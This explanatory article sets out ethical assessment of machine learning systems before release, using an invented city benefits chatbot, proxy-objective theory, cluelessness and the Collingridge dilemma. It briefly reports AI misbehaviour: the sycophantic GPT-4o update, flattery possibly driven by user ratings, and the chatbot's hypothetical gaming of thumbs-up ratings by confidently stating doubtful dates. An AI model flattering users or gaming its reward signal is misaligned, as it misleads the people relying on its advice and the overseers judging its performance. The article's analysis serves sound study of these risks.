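# Ethical assessment of machine learning systems whose consequences are unclear

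## What makes a system's consequences unclear

A machine learning system is software that learns its behaviour from examples. Companies and public bodies use such systems to sort job applications, flag suspicious payments, recommend videos and hold conversations. Assessing one ethically means judging whom it may harm, how badly, and whether anyone should use it and on what terms. A *pre-deployment assessment* is the process of making that judgement before anyone puts the system into use, so it depends mostly on facts about the future. Tests supply some of these facts. Others depend on what people will do with the system, and some concern effects nobody has thought of yet.

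### Learned and programmed systems

An ordinary program that decides who qualifies for a housing benefit consists of rules written by a programmer, such as one for income, one for savings and one for the number of children. If the program wrongly rejects a family, someone can find the faulty line and correct it. An auditor can also read every rule before the program handles any cases.

A learned system contains no such lines. Its designers choose data and an *objective*, the quantity that training pushes the system to increase or reduce, and training produces the behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes this process in deep learning, the method behind current language models. Data passes through layers of small processing units, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. When the model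 makes a mistake, the training algorithm changes the weights to improve its performance. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold the patterns that improved performance, none of which a programmer wrote down.

Language models usually go through a further stage of training that fits them to a use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one version, in which the company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, scores each response with reward signals (such as whether it is correct or whether users like it), and updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The choice and relative weighting of the signals shape the model's behaviour. A designer who wants a more careful model therefore adjusts the signals and then checks how the model behaves.

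Developers usually have to test a model to find out what it will do, because they cannot read this off its weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, attributed developers' poor understanding of their own models mainly to the fact that nobody programs them in the traditional sense. Good average performance also doesn't establish what a model will do in a particular case. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that a model's average error falls along a smooth, predictable curve as developers add data, computing power and size, while individual abilities can appear abruptly. In the paper's example, versions of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time when they had fewer than 6 billion weights, 8% of the time at 13 billion,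 and 80% of the time at 175 billion. Any one task is such a small part of what a model does that performance on it can change quickly without noticeably affecting the average. A harmful ability could appear in the same way.

The *city assistant* is an invented system for trying out these ideas. It is a chatbot that answers residents' questions about housing and benefits in 100,000 conversations a month. A company built it from a general-purpose language model and supplies it under its own name, which makes the company the *provider*. The city uses it and is the *deployer*. Residents can give any answer a thumbs-up, and the provider uses those ratings to train the assistant further.

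### From objective to harm

The objective in that further training is the rate of thumbs-up, which is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. The city wants good advice, which is much harder to measure than residents' approval.

An *omitted attribute* is something people value that the system affects but its objective does not include. One example is whether the resident receives the benefit two months later, since the rating arrives long before the money does. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) calls these "unmentioned attributes" and gives the example of a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the objective. Revenue is straightforward to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so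 they leave well-being out even though no one decided it was unimportant. Optimizing hard for this proxy can then reduce what it is meant to represent.

A *failure mode* is a way a system can go wrong. For example, the city assistant might quote last year's deadline for appealing against a refused benefit. A *hazard* is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as the assistant giving out the old deadline while residents rely on it without checking. *Harm* is a setback to the interests or rights of a person or group, or damage to a shared good. In this example, the harm is that a tenant appeals too late and loses the money.

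The distinction between hazard and harm comes from safety engineering. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), Nancy Leveson and John Thomas's guide to one method of hazard analysis, gives the example of a chemical plant that releases toxic material. On some days the wind carries the material away from people and nobody is harmed. Engineers cannot control the wind, but they can keep the material inside the plant, so they try to prevent the release. Similarly, the city cannot influence whether a resident has a well-informed friend who will catch the wrong date, but it can influence what the assistant tells people.

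Leveson and Thomas also warn against equating hazards with broken parts. An aircraft can fly into a hillside while every component is working. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) describes a similar problem in services like the city's. If an automated agent replaces human staff and has learned only the prestige variety of a language, people who speak a colloquial variety may lose access to welfare services, and these may be the people who most need them. An assessor who looked only for malfunctions could miss this harm.

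An *incident* is an event in which the use of an AI system led directly or indirectly to harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, gives a similar definition in its explainer *Name it to tame it*. The harms it counts are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of legally protected rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which is closer to a near miss than to a standing condition. "Hazard" can therefore mean different things in incident databases and engineering manuals.

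### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Once assessors have listed the hazards, they still have to say how likely the harms are, and often they can't. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable uncertainty, which he called risk, from uncertainty that no one can measure. Stirling (2010), in *Keep it complex*, an essay on scientific advice, applies that distinction to policy and emphasizes a deeper problem, ignorance. Under *risk*, assessors know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under *uncertainty*, they know the outcomes but not the probabilities. Under *ignorance*, there are outcomes they have not thought of. In everyday usage and in many official documents, all three are called "risk". The definition from the standards body ISO, which Tan and colleagues adopt, combines the consequence of an event with its likelihood, so it can be applied only if someone can estimate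 the likelihood.

Sometimes somebody can. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, estimated how often one model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, would respond to a request for self-harm content instead of refusing it. The model refused 97.8% of such requests in a standard test. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 5 queries in 10,000 were of this kind. Multiplying the two gives

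(1 − 0.978) × 0.0005 ≈ 0.00001,

or roughly one query in 100,000. If the city assistant refused as often, if its users resembled WildChat's, and if each conversation held one query, the city could expect about one such response a month.

Much depends on the second "if." People facing eviction may raise self-harm far more often than people trying out a chatbot, and the city has no count of how often its residents do. Without that figure, the problem is one of uncertainty rather than risk. A precise-looking number can easily hide this. Stirling describes 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, many with tiny error ranges or none. Taken together, their results differed by orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies.

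His example of ignorance is the damage that halogenated hydrocarbons did to the ozone layer. The chemicals had seemed inert and benign, and no one's formal list of possible risks included this damage. No one can give such an example for the city assistant, because a harm that someone can name no longer belongs in the category.

Different parts of an assessment deal with risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Testing deals with risk by measuring how often failures occur, but only those that somebody thought to test for. Uncertainty matters most in the decision about release, where assessors can use rules that need no probabilities, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They can reduce ignorance by tracing paths to harm, reading about past incidents and testing without a script, which can uncover some harms they had not imagined. They can prepare for the harms they still miss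 by opening the system to a few people at a time and keeping the means to withdraw it.

Standard tests are a weak tool for that wider search. Yu and colleagues sorted 210 safety benchmarks, which are fixed test sets for comparing models, by the kind of problem each one tested for. They placed 170 among risks that researchers had already verified and 33 among risks that researchers anticipated but did not fully understand. Another 5 covered known phenomena that safety testing had neglected, and only 2 looked for entirely unforeseen problems. Part of this imbalance comes from the format, because a fixed list of questions covers only what its writers thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) finds that red-teaming, where testers play the part of attackers, is similarly limited by the testers' imagination and assumptions. It proposes that people and machines write structured stories about harms that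 have not happened yet, but acknowledges that such methods barely exist in institutional form.

### The Collingridge dilemma

As people use a technology, they learn more about its consequences but tend to lose the freedom to change it. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, when a technology is easy to control, too little is known about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

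Technologies become hard to change through *entrenchment*, in which people, firms and institutions arrange themselves around a technology until changing it means changing them as well. Collingridge studied system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, which had long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. He still thought control was possible, and advised keeping several options open and preferring designs in which mistakes can be found quickly and corrected cheaply. Where nobody knows what a remedy would cost, he favoured the option with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the choice is wrong.

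Critics have complained that Collingridge's dilemma draws too sharp a line between early and late, and between a technology and the society that shapes it. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge wanted affected people to share in decisions but did not explain how to identify them in advance, a gap that matters directly for assessment. Neither criticism removes the basic tension. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) treats this tension as a product of human decisions and institutions, which can make it milder or worse.

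General-purpose models make consequences harder to foresee, partly because even their uses are unknown at the start, whereas an assessor of a tower block knows that people will live in it. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a study of policing, Relins and Birks (2026) observe that a user can direct such a model by prompt alone to an "effectively unbounded range of tasks", while official guidance still assumes a tool with one purpose. They would pause operational use of these models in policing until adequate evidence exists. A pause keeps the systems easier to change, but the evidence must then be gathered without everyday use, and they call for a national safety infrastructure to do this.

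A narrow product built on a general model has the same problem. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, trained GPT-3 further for the game, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic, according to Ganguli and colleagues. Residents will likewise ask the city assistant about debt, divorce and other topics the city never planned for. New uses can also spread faster than anyone studies them. Cheating on schoolwork with general-purpose AI went from negligible to widespread within a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

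Software has an advantage over a nuclear power station when a provider runs the model on its own computers, because the provider can replace it for every user at once. When OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025, the full rollback took around 24 hours, which Collingridge would have called a low control cost.

The ability to withdraw a model belongs mostly to its provider. It disappears when a developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, because no one can recall the copies. Withdrawal also becomes harder as users come to depend on a particular model. OpenAI (2026) describes withdrawing GPT-4o during a later launch, then restoring it after some paying users said they needed more time to move their work elsewhere. The company later set the model's retirement from ChatGPT for February 2026. A city that had closed its telephone advice line would find it harder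 than the provider does to switch off the assistant. A rollback also restores only the software and does not undo harm such as a tenant's missed appeal deadline.

### The steps of an assessment

The work runs in roughly this order, although a surprising test result will often send the assessors back to an earlier step:

1. State what the system optimises and what that leaves out.
2. Trace how the system could cause harm, and to whom.
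3. Search past incidents, and question language models, for harms still missing from the list.
4. Test the system, including for behaviour that no existing test covers.
5. Write the *impact assessment*, the record of who may be affected, how, and what the provider or deployer will do about it.
6. Decide whether to release the system, and on what conditions.
7. Open it to more people or uses step by step (a *staged release*), with a decision at each step and a way back.

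## Why judging a system before release means forecasting what it will do

A city deciding in March whether to open its assistant in April can't yet know what residents will complain about. Waiting doesn't avoid the problem, because it is also a decision, and it leaves residents with whatever advice they get now. Either way, the city has to rely on evidence about which outcomes to expect, including evidence it could get by investigating further. Expectations about what a system will do to people are forecasts, so a judgement made before release rests on forecasts even if nobody writes them down.

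This argument assumes that the standard for a decision should be one the decider can apply at the time. Some philosophers reject that assumption.

### Expected and actual consequences

Frank Jackson published the best-known test case in 1991, and *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason 2013) examines what it proves. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one would cure John and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If B is in fact the cure, prescribing it would have the best outcome, yet Jackson thinks Jill clearly ought to prescribe A, even though she knows that A is not the best of the three.

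Some invented numbers show how lopsided the choice is. Let a complete cure be worth 10, partial relief 8 and death −10,000. The *expected value* of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With even odds, prescribing B is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10,000) = −4,995,

against about 8 for A. Jill would have to be at least 99.98% sure that B was the cure before it became the better choice. She has no test that could make her so sure. A provider choosing between two versions of an assistant, one of which invents deadlines, usually does have one.

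Mason calls the two rival views objectivism and prospectivism. Objectivists hold that the right act is the one that would actually have the best consequences. Prospectivists hold that it is the one it would be rational to choose given the limits on what the agent can know. Jackson's case doesn't force objectivists to abandon their view, and Fred Feldman maintained it while discussing a case with the same structure. Mason defends prospectivism, but she agrees that the example alone is no argument for it and that people use "right" in both senses. If Jill later learns that blood type determines which drug works, she can sensibly say that B would have been the right one, because she wants to do better next time.

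This dispute matters less for a release decision than it might seem, because even an objectivist city can only aim at the best actual outcome by estimating which option will produce it. Even in hindsight, blaming the release for its consequences requires a view about what would have happened without it. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (2024), thinks that such claims make the foundations of objectivism about consequences "highly dubious".

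Prospectivism also has difficulty when probabilities are unknown, because "Do what is best on the evidence" then gives little help. Mason discusses an example from Holly Smith in which a doctor called Harry must choose among three treatments. At worst, one would leave the patient without the use of a foot, another without the use of the left hand, and the third without the use of the right hand, which would be the worst of the three. Harry knows this, but he doesn't know how likely each outcome is. A colleague tells him that the treatment that endangers the foot isn't the prospectively best one, but he might still reasonably choose it because its worst outcome is the mildest. Assessors therefore also need rules for choosing without probabilities.

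### Foreseeability, negligence and luck

If expectations are the standard, it matters whose they are. A provider might sincerely believe that its assistant is harmless because it never checked, and judging the provider by that belief would reward it for not checking. Judging it by the beliefs of a perfectly rational agent would be too demanding for anyone, and Mason adds that such an agent would never end up in the situations real people face. She settles on a *reasonable agent*, someone who is rational enough and good enough at estimating probabilities and seeing which values are at stake. A harm is *reasonably foreseeable* if a reasonable agent in the decider's position would have recognised it as a real possibility, even if nobody actually foresaw it.

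Mason also describes a driver approaching a familiar junction in the middle of the night. The driver wants to speed through to get home and send an email that could save many people a lot of money. Other cars are rare and the driver would probably see one, but a crash at that speed would probably kill someone. Suppose no car is coming. Speeding through would then be safe, but the driver can't know that, so a prospectivist wouldn't call the choice permissible just because the road is empty.

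Suppose a second driver takes the same risk on the same evidence and hits a car. Most people would blame this driver far more, although the only difference between the two was outside their control. Philosophers call this *moral luck*. Foreseeability helps to separate the drivers' conduct from its results. *Negligence* is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take against a foreseeable harm, so in this sense the drivers are equally at fault. The second driver owes more afterwards because there is now a victim. The law considers both conduct and results, since a negligence claim for compensation generally requires that the carelessness caused some damage.

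Two cities could release the same assistant without checking the appeal deadlines it gives, and a tenant might lose a claim in only one of them because well-informed friends happen to catch every wrong date in the other. Both cities were equally careless, so a clean record is weak evidence of a good assessment. A provider that searched seriously may still cause a harm that no reasonable search would have found, as the makers of ozone-destroying chemicals did. It should repair what it can, but it wasn't negligent. The next provider will have less of an excuse, because once a harm is public knowledge, anyone building something similar can foresee it.

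### Duties, rights and what needs little forecasting

Many people think a city must not expose residents to undue risk or violate their rights, however large the overall benefit. Applying these duties to a system still requires forecasting who could be exposed to what. A right to privacy applies to the assistant if residents will type in medical details that somebody else can read, and a rule against discrimination applies if some residents will get worse answers than others. Greaves says more generally in *Cluelessness* (2016) that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

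Absolute duties need probabilities as well. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that when an absolute duty only might apply, theories built on such duties are in danger of becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. Suppose the city must never cause a resident to lose a benefit they are entitled to. If the slightest chance of this rules out an act, the city must also close its telephone line, since human advisers make mistakes. If only certainty rules it out, the duty will hardly ever apply. The city could set a threshold, say a 1% chance, but the answer then depends on what counts as one act. If each conversation carries a one-in-100,000 chance of a lost benefit, every conversation passes easily. Over a month of 100,000 independent conversations, the chance of at least one loss is

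1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 0.63,

and the month fails. Both calculations use a forecast of the error rate, and the second also needs one of how many people will use the assistant.

Some objections to a system require little knowledge of what it will do. The provider may have trained the assistant on residents' case files without their consent. A department may let it settle claims although the law reserves that power for named officials. The refusal letters it writes may give no reasons and no way to contest the decision. An assessor can establish all of this from contracts, statutes and draft letters before residents use the assistant, and accurate decisions wouldn't make up for these faults.

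The philosopher Seth Lazar gives a larger example in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He argues that an artificial superintelligence could be safe and aligned with human values and still damage democracy by relieving people of control over their own lives. A company that aims to build one without considering how the public would control it is already open to criticism.

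It makes sense to check consent, authority and appeals early, because the checks take little effort and a serious failing can settle whether to release the system. Forecasting is still necessary, because an assistant with full consent, proper authority and a working appeals process can give ruinous advice. These checks also depend on forecasts. Residents can't give informed consent unless someone tells them what might go wrong, and a missing appeal matters much more when the system's decision can lead to eviction.

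### Cluelessness

Even a careful forecast covers only a tiny part of a decision's consequences. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that our ignorance of the rest undermines consequentialism, the view that consequences alone make acts right or wrong. In an example from Greaves, helping an old lady across the road slightly delays her, the helper and many people they pass. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds will very probably change which child. That child will do things the other would not have done, and so will the child's descendants. The value of these differences easily exceeds the value of the help. An assistant that sends a resident to the benefits office on Tuesday instead of Wednesday has the same kind of effects. According to a teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, our ignorance of such effects implies that if consequentialism were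 true, it would be almost impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in initiating the Holocaust.

Greaves points out that the number of people an act affects grows with each generation, so we can't expect its effects to fade with time. We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit at random, the total's typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects, reaching about 100 units after 10,000 effects. Greaves therefore concedes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will actually turn out better than another.

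Her reply is that *expected* value survives. Take two possible distant futures, E₁ and E₂. Releasing the assistant might lead to E₁ and withholding it to E₂, or the other way round. If nobody has any more reason to believe one story than the other, both deserve the same probability, *p*. With V for the value of a future, their contribution to the difference in expected value between releasing and withholding is

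*p*(V(E₁) − V(E₂)) + *p*(V(E₂) − V(E₁)) = 0.

Only the foreseeable effects remain. Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The unrestricted principle leads to contradictions. Someone who knows nothing about a book's cover could give "red" a probability of one half by considering only red and not red, or a much smaller probability by considering red, blue, yellow and so on. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false but thinks some restricted version must be true, because ordinary reasoning about coins and medical trials depends on it. She thinks it clearly applies to the mirror-image stories about the distant future.

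She doesn't think this reply covers every case. In what she calls *complex cluelessness*, there are specific reasons to expect one option to have better indirect effects, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Evaluators count the deaths it prevents among young children, but saving children also changes the size of the population, with effects that could be good or bad and may be larger than the direct benefit. She also mentions the worry that outside funding for health services could weaken citizens' demands that their own government provide them.

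The city assistant raises a similar problem. It may help more people claim the benefits they are owed, but by making complicated rules bearable, it may also weaken the pressure to simplify them. These two effects are not symmetric, so the equation above does not cancel them out. Greaves says that any large-scale government policy decision has this structure. She suggests representing this kind of uncertainty with a set of probability estimates, some of which favour one option and some the other. On the version she finds most promising, it can be indeterminate whether an option is permissible. But she also observes that people make everyday choices with the same structure, such as which job to accept, without being especially troubled.

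In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) replies to Lenman that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and that this is reason enough to recommend them. *Bracketing Cluelessness* develops ways to set aside the effects we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

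Lenman's objection limits what an assessment can claim, since no one can certify that a release will be best for the world over the next thousand years. But it gives no reason to ignore a wrong deadline that will cost tenants money next month. It applies equally to withholding the assistant, so it isn't a reason to prefer caution over release.

### Speculation presented as fact

Forecasters can also err by taking their own scenarios too seriously. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticized ethicists for this in debates about human enhancement through nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. They began with an "if" about a barely possible technology, then treated the technology as real and concluded that its consequences needed immediate attention.

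One of Nordmann's examples comes from the minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. Paralysed patients could send 2 bits of information per minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later. According to the minutes, they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann objected that spelling out words by an effort of concentration was not an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so the earlier gains were no basis for that forecast.

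He thought such debates wasted ethical concern, which he considered scarce. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) gave the example of ethicists who discussed devices that might one day read thoughts but mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, an existing treatment for Parkinson's disease that can also alter moods and personalities. Nordmann and Rip called for "reality checks" on the promises surrounding a technology. Nordmann would begin with the claims people are making now and ask how credible they are and whether the technology solves an acknowledged problem. A city could ask the same questions of any provider who promises that an assistant will shorten queues.

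This criticism does not apply to most pre-deployment assessment, because the system already exists and a failure such as a chatbot quoting an outdated deadline is plausible. It does apply to an assessment team that spends half its time on powers the assistant may never have, because the team's working hours are limited even if the public's capacity for concern is not.

But Nordmann's remedy also requires forecasting, because someone has to decide which futures are credible. In 2007 he gave human-level machine intelligence by 2050 as an example of something that "remains incredible". In 2025 Lazar reported that Gary Marcus, a noted AI sceptic, expected it within two decades and the AI researcher Yann LeCun within one. An unlikely harm can also still deserve attention if it would be severe enough. Armin Grunwald, who reviewed the dispute over nanotechnology, concluded that speculation has a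 place in ethical reflection.

### Lazar's technological horizon

Lazar defends *anticipatory ethics*, which means trying to identify a technology's ethical problems early enough to change it. He accepts that its record is poor. Some writers expected the internet to trap everyone in echo chambers, targeted advertising to control people's behavior, and text from language models to destroy democratic institutions on its own. He thinks they predicted society's future from a technology's properties and neglected the institutions around it and the ways people would repurpose it.

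His first remedy is to give up all-things-considered predictions, which try to account for every influence on how things will turn out. The second is to stay within the *technological horizon*, the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about present AI systems and present society. Forecasters should consider plausible extensions of today's systems and hold the social setting relatively fixed. If they let both vary freely, there are so many possibilities that almost nothing constrains the speculation. People also have no way to intervene on a purely hypothetical system, short of stopping AI research altogether.

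Within that range, Lazar wants forecasters to identify features of a system that make particular good or bad outcomes more likely in a given setting, but not inevitable. He gives the example of AI agents, which carry out complex tasks without direct supervision. Large technology companies already hold considerable power over the users of their platforms, and agents that greatly extend what their owners can do are likely to concentrate that power further. Lazar says other forces may offset this tendency, and he treats it as a reason to design agents differently.

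The city's assessors could work the same way. They could report that the assistant states uncertain dates as confidently as certain ones, and that this is more likely to cost tenants money if the city closes its telephone line. This would be more useful than an all-things-considered prediction that the assistant will increase evictions, which depends on rents, courts and the economy, because it identifies two things the city can change. But the city must eventually say yes or no to the whole system, and a list of such tendencies can't settle that without the overall judgement that Lazar's method postpones.

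Lazar thinks anticipation is most needed under four conditions:

1. The technology is advancing rapidly.
2. The gap between a research discovery and its use across society could be small.
3. The possible outcomes range widely from good to bad.
4. There are ways to influence those outcomes beforehand.

He considers the second condition contentious for AI because new technologies often take years to become useful products. But he argues that the companies that conduct or finance the most advanced AI research already own or control computer systems on which every sector of society depends. New models are compatible with many of these systems, so an update can reach billions of people. The research behind Google's search engine took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of users. By 2010, he writes, research on predicting clicks could go from a conference talk to 700 million Facebook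 users within months. On the fourth condition, he contrasts AI with human cloning. Ethicists can advise on whether to proceed with cloning but can't adjust the process, whereas AI developers can build safeguards into the product. They have a reason to do so early, given Collingridge's point that systems become harder to change as people come to depend on them.

Lazar also answers the moral complaints. He argues that a conditional forecast ("if agents can do this, then that becomes more likely") doesn't advertise the technology, and that whether attention to future harms reduces attention to present ones is an empirical question. More debatably, he places transformative AI, which would rapidly change almost every part of society, within the horizon. It belongs there only if it will resemble present systems and arrive in a world much like today's. Lazar expects both but acknowledges that reasonable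 experts disagree.

### Did early warnings reduce discrimination?

Lazar's main evidence that anticipation works concerns discrimination. Researchers warned that careless use of machine learning in decisions would disadvantage minorities. He argues that the harm so far has been less severe than a reader of that research might have feared, partly because of the warnings. Researchers exposed predictable biases, proposed remedies and argued against using systems that no one could fix. He cites Google's racist photo classification, its early search results for "black girls" and facial recognition that was less accurate for some groups. He says that in each case someone identified the problem early and the system was amended or improved.

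The explanation is plausible, but the same facts fit others. The researchers may have overestimated the danger. Much of the harm may have gone uncounted, since a rejected applicant rarely learns that an algorithm was responsible. Companies may have acted because of bad publicity after the fact. Lazar doesn't count the harms or compare these systems with ones whose makers received no warning. His examples also include products already on the market, so they support early correction better than forecasting before release. He allows for this by saying that researchers intervened beforehand "or at least early". The argument also risks being impossible to disprove, because many harms would have shown that the warnings were right, while few harms are taken to show that they worked.

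Researchers could get better evidence by tracking the gaps in error rates between groups, both in products that critics had named and in similar products that they had not. If the gaps narrowed sooner in the named products, the warnings probably had some effect, unless the critics had picked the worst cases, which had the most room to improve. Company records could show whether a particular warning led someone to change or cancel a system. To estimate how much harm this prevented, researchers would still need to know how many people the unchanged system would have affected.

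A city can make its own warnings easier to check if its assessors write down, before release, which harm they expect, among whom and how often, and what they changed as a result. If they predict that the assistant will give wrong deadlines in 2% of conversations about appeals, and the provider then corrects the assistant's source of dates, they can run the old and new versions on the same questions. The difference in error rates shows how much the correction helped, and residents don't have to use the faulty version.

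## Stating what the system optimises and what that leaves out

The assessor's first task is to write down the objective, then list what the system affects but the objective leaves out. The assessor needs only to ask the provider precise questions, not to run tests. "We train it to be helpful" is too vague an answer. In the city assistant's further training, the objective is the share of rated answers that get a thumbs-up. A full statement would also cover who rates answers and when, how the provider treats unrated answers, and which other signals it uses and how it weights them.

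### Actual and ideal targets

The people who use a system often don't know what it optimises. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations that use algorithms in health care, describes an imagined case in which an auditor asks a hospital team which variable its "risk engine" predicts. The team lead replies that it predicts risk. The auditor learns only from the developer's promotional material that it predicts each patient's medical spending over the next year, which the guide calls the *actual target*. The auditor also records the *ideal target*, which is what the algorithm should predict given the decision it supports. This team uses the scores to choose patients for extra help, so the ideal target is the need for care that extra help could meet.

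The city assistant supports residents' decisions about which form to send, by what date, and whether to speak to an adviser. Its ideal target is roughly that residents receive what they are entitled to without needless trouble. Working back from there to the thumbs-up produces a list of omissions:

| What the assistant affects | Do ratings count it? | Where the city could look |
|---|---|---|
| Whether residents like the answer | Yes | The ratings |
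| Whether the advice is correct | Only if the resident notices a mistake | A sample of answers that a benefits officer checks |
| Whether the resident receives the benefit | No, because the money comes weeks later | Claims records |
| Whether residents still seek human help when they need it | No | Calls and visits to the advice service |
| What happens to people who give up halfway | No, because they rarely rate anything | Abandoned conversations and a short survey |
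| How much time staff spend correcting bad claims | No | Staff time records |

Users often rate correct advice highly, so ratings are a reasonable proxy to start from. They are less reliable when the truth is unwelcome. A resident who doesn't qualify for a benefit may give a thumbs-down to an answer that correctly says so. OpenAI thinks user ratings may have contributed to the flattery in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

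No such list is complete, and some omissions do little damage. For each item, assessors can ask whether the system could raise its score by doing worse on that item. For example, the assistant might get more thumbs-up ratings by stating doubtful dates confidently or never mentioning the advice line.

### How optimising a proxy can backfire

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this question mathematically. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute people care about. Their *utility*, U, rises with each attribute. The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and rises with each of them. A resource constraint limits which states are possible, and increasing any attribute uses more of the resource. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The system changes the world gradually and eventually raises the proxy as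 high as the constraint allows.

Under Theorem 1, if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. If one were above its floor, lowering it slightly would free some of the resource, and the system could use that to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then be higher, so the original state wasn't the best one for the proxy and the process would not have settled there.

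In their content-recommendation example, utility is the sum of the four attributes (advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being), and their squares may add up to at most 100, which stands for users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality. Take an invented starting point of (1, 1, 7, 7), with high diversity and well-being, and for simplicity set every floor at zero. If the system raises revenue and engagement quality equally and uses the whole resource throughout, it passes through these states:

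| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy (revenue + engagement) | Utility (sum of all four) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimisation raises utility, because revenue and engagement rise a lot while diversity and well-being fall only a little. After (5, 5, 5, 5), the losses from each further step outweigh the gains. A designer who watched only the proxy would miss this decline, because the proxy keeps rising. Between the last two rows it rises by about 1% while utility falls by about 12%.

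Theorem 1 alone doesn't show that optimisation does harm. A service that started at (1, 1, 1, 1), with a utility of 4, would end up at 14.1 despite losing all its diversity and well-being. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which a loss is certain. For any chosen level of utility, however low, the states that are both possible and at least that good must form a *compact* set, which loosely means that going too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Then, if an omitted attribute has a low enough floor, optimising any proxy that leaves it out will bring utility down to that level or lower. (If the process never settles, utility may recover at times, but it keeps falling back.) Compactness is also necessary. If it fails for some level, a system can push some incomplete proxy to its limit while utility keeps returning to that level or above.

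The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. People care less about extra revenue when they already have plenty, or each further gain in revenue uses more of the resource. The low floor matters as much, because a family can lose its home over a missed appeal, while a tasteless joke from the city assistant can do only limited damage. An assessor with limited time should therefore give most attention to omissions whose worst case is very bad.

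### Revising the objective along the way

The designers could stop at (5, 5, 5, 5), which has the highest utility the constraint allows. To find such points in general, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the extra utility from a small increase in it, divided by the extra resource the increase uses. In the example, an attribute with value *s* has sensitivity 1/(2*s*). At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality but only about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities equal 0.1. Beyond that point, diversity and well-being have the higher sensitivities, so the proxy no longer covers the attributes that matter most.

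A proxy made of the most sensitive attributes is provably safe for small changes, because raising it also raises utility. A designer can therefore watch the state, replace the proxy when the sensitivities change, and keep improving until the most sensitive omitted attributes matter as much as those in the proxy. This result needs two further assumptions. The system must be *efficient*, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only when it uses the freed resource for the proxy, and it must change the world slowly compared with how often the designer steps in. Without efficiency, a system might destroy a great deal of diversity for a trivial gain in revenue, and the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

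Another remedy is to forbid the system from changing anything the proxy omits. Any improvement in the proxy then raises true utility, but there may be little room for improvement. At (1, 1, 7, 7) diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units, and revenue and engagement quality use the other 2, so the system could do nothing useful. Combining the two remedies works better. At each step the designer lets the system trade only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one and freezes the rest. Trading revenue against diversity gives (5, 1, 5, 7), with a utility of 18. Trading engagement quality against well-being then gives (5, 5, 5, 5), with a utility of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always converges to the best possible state in their model.

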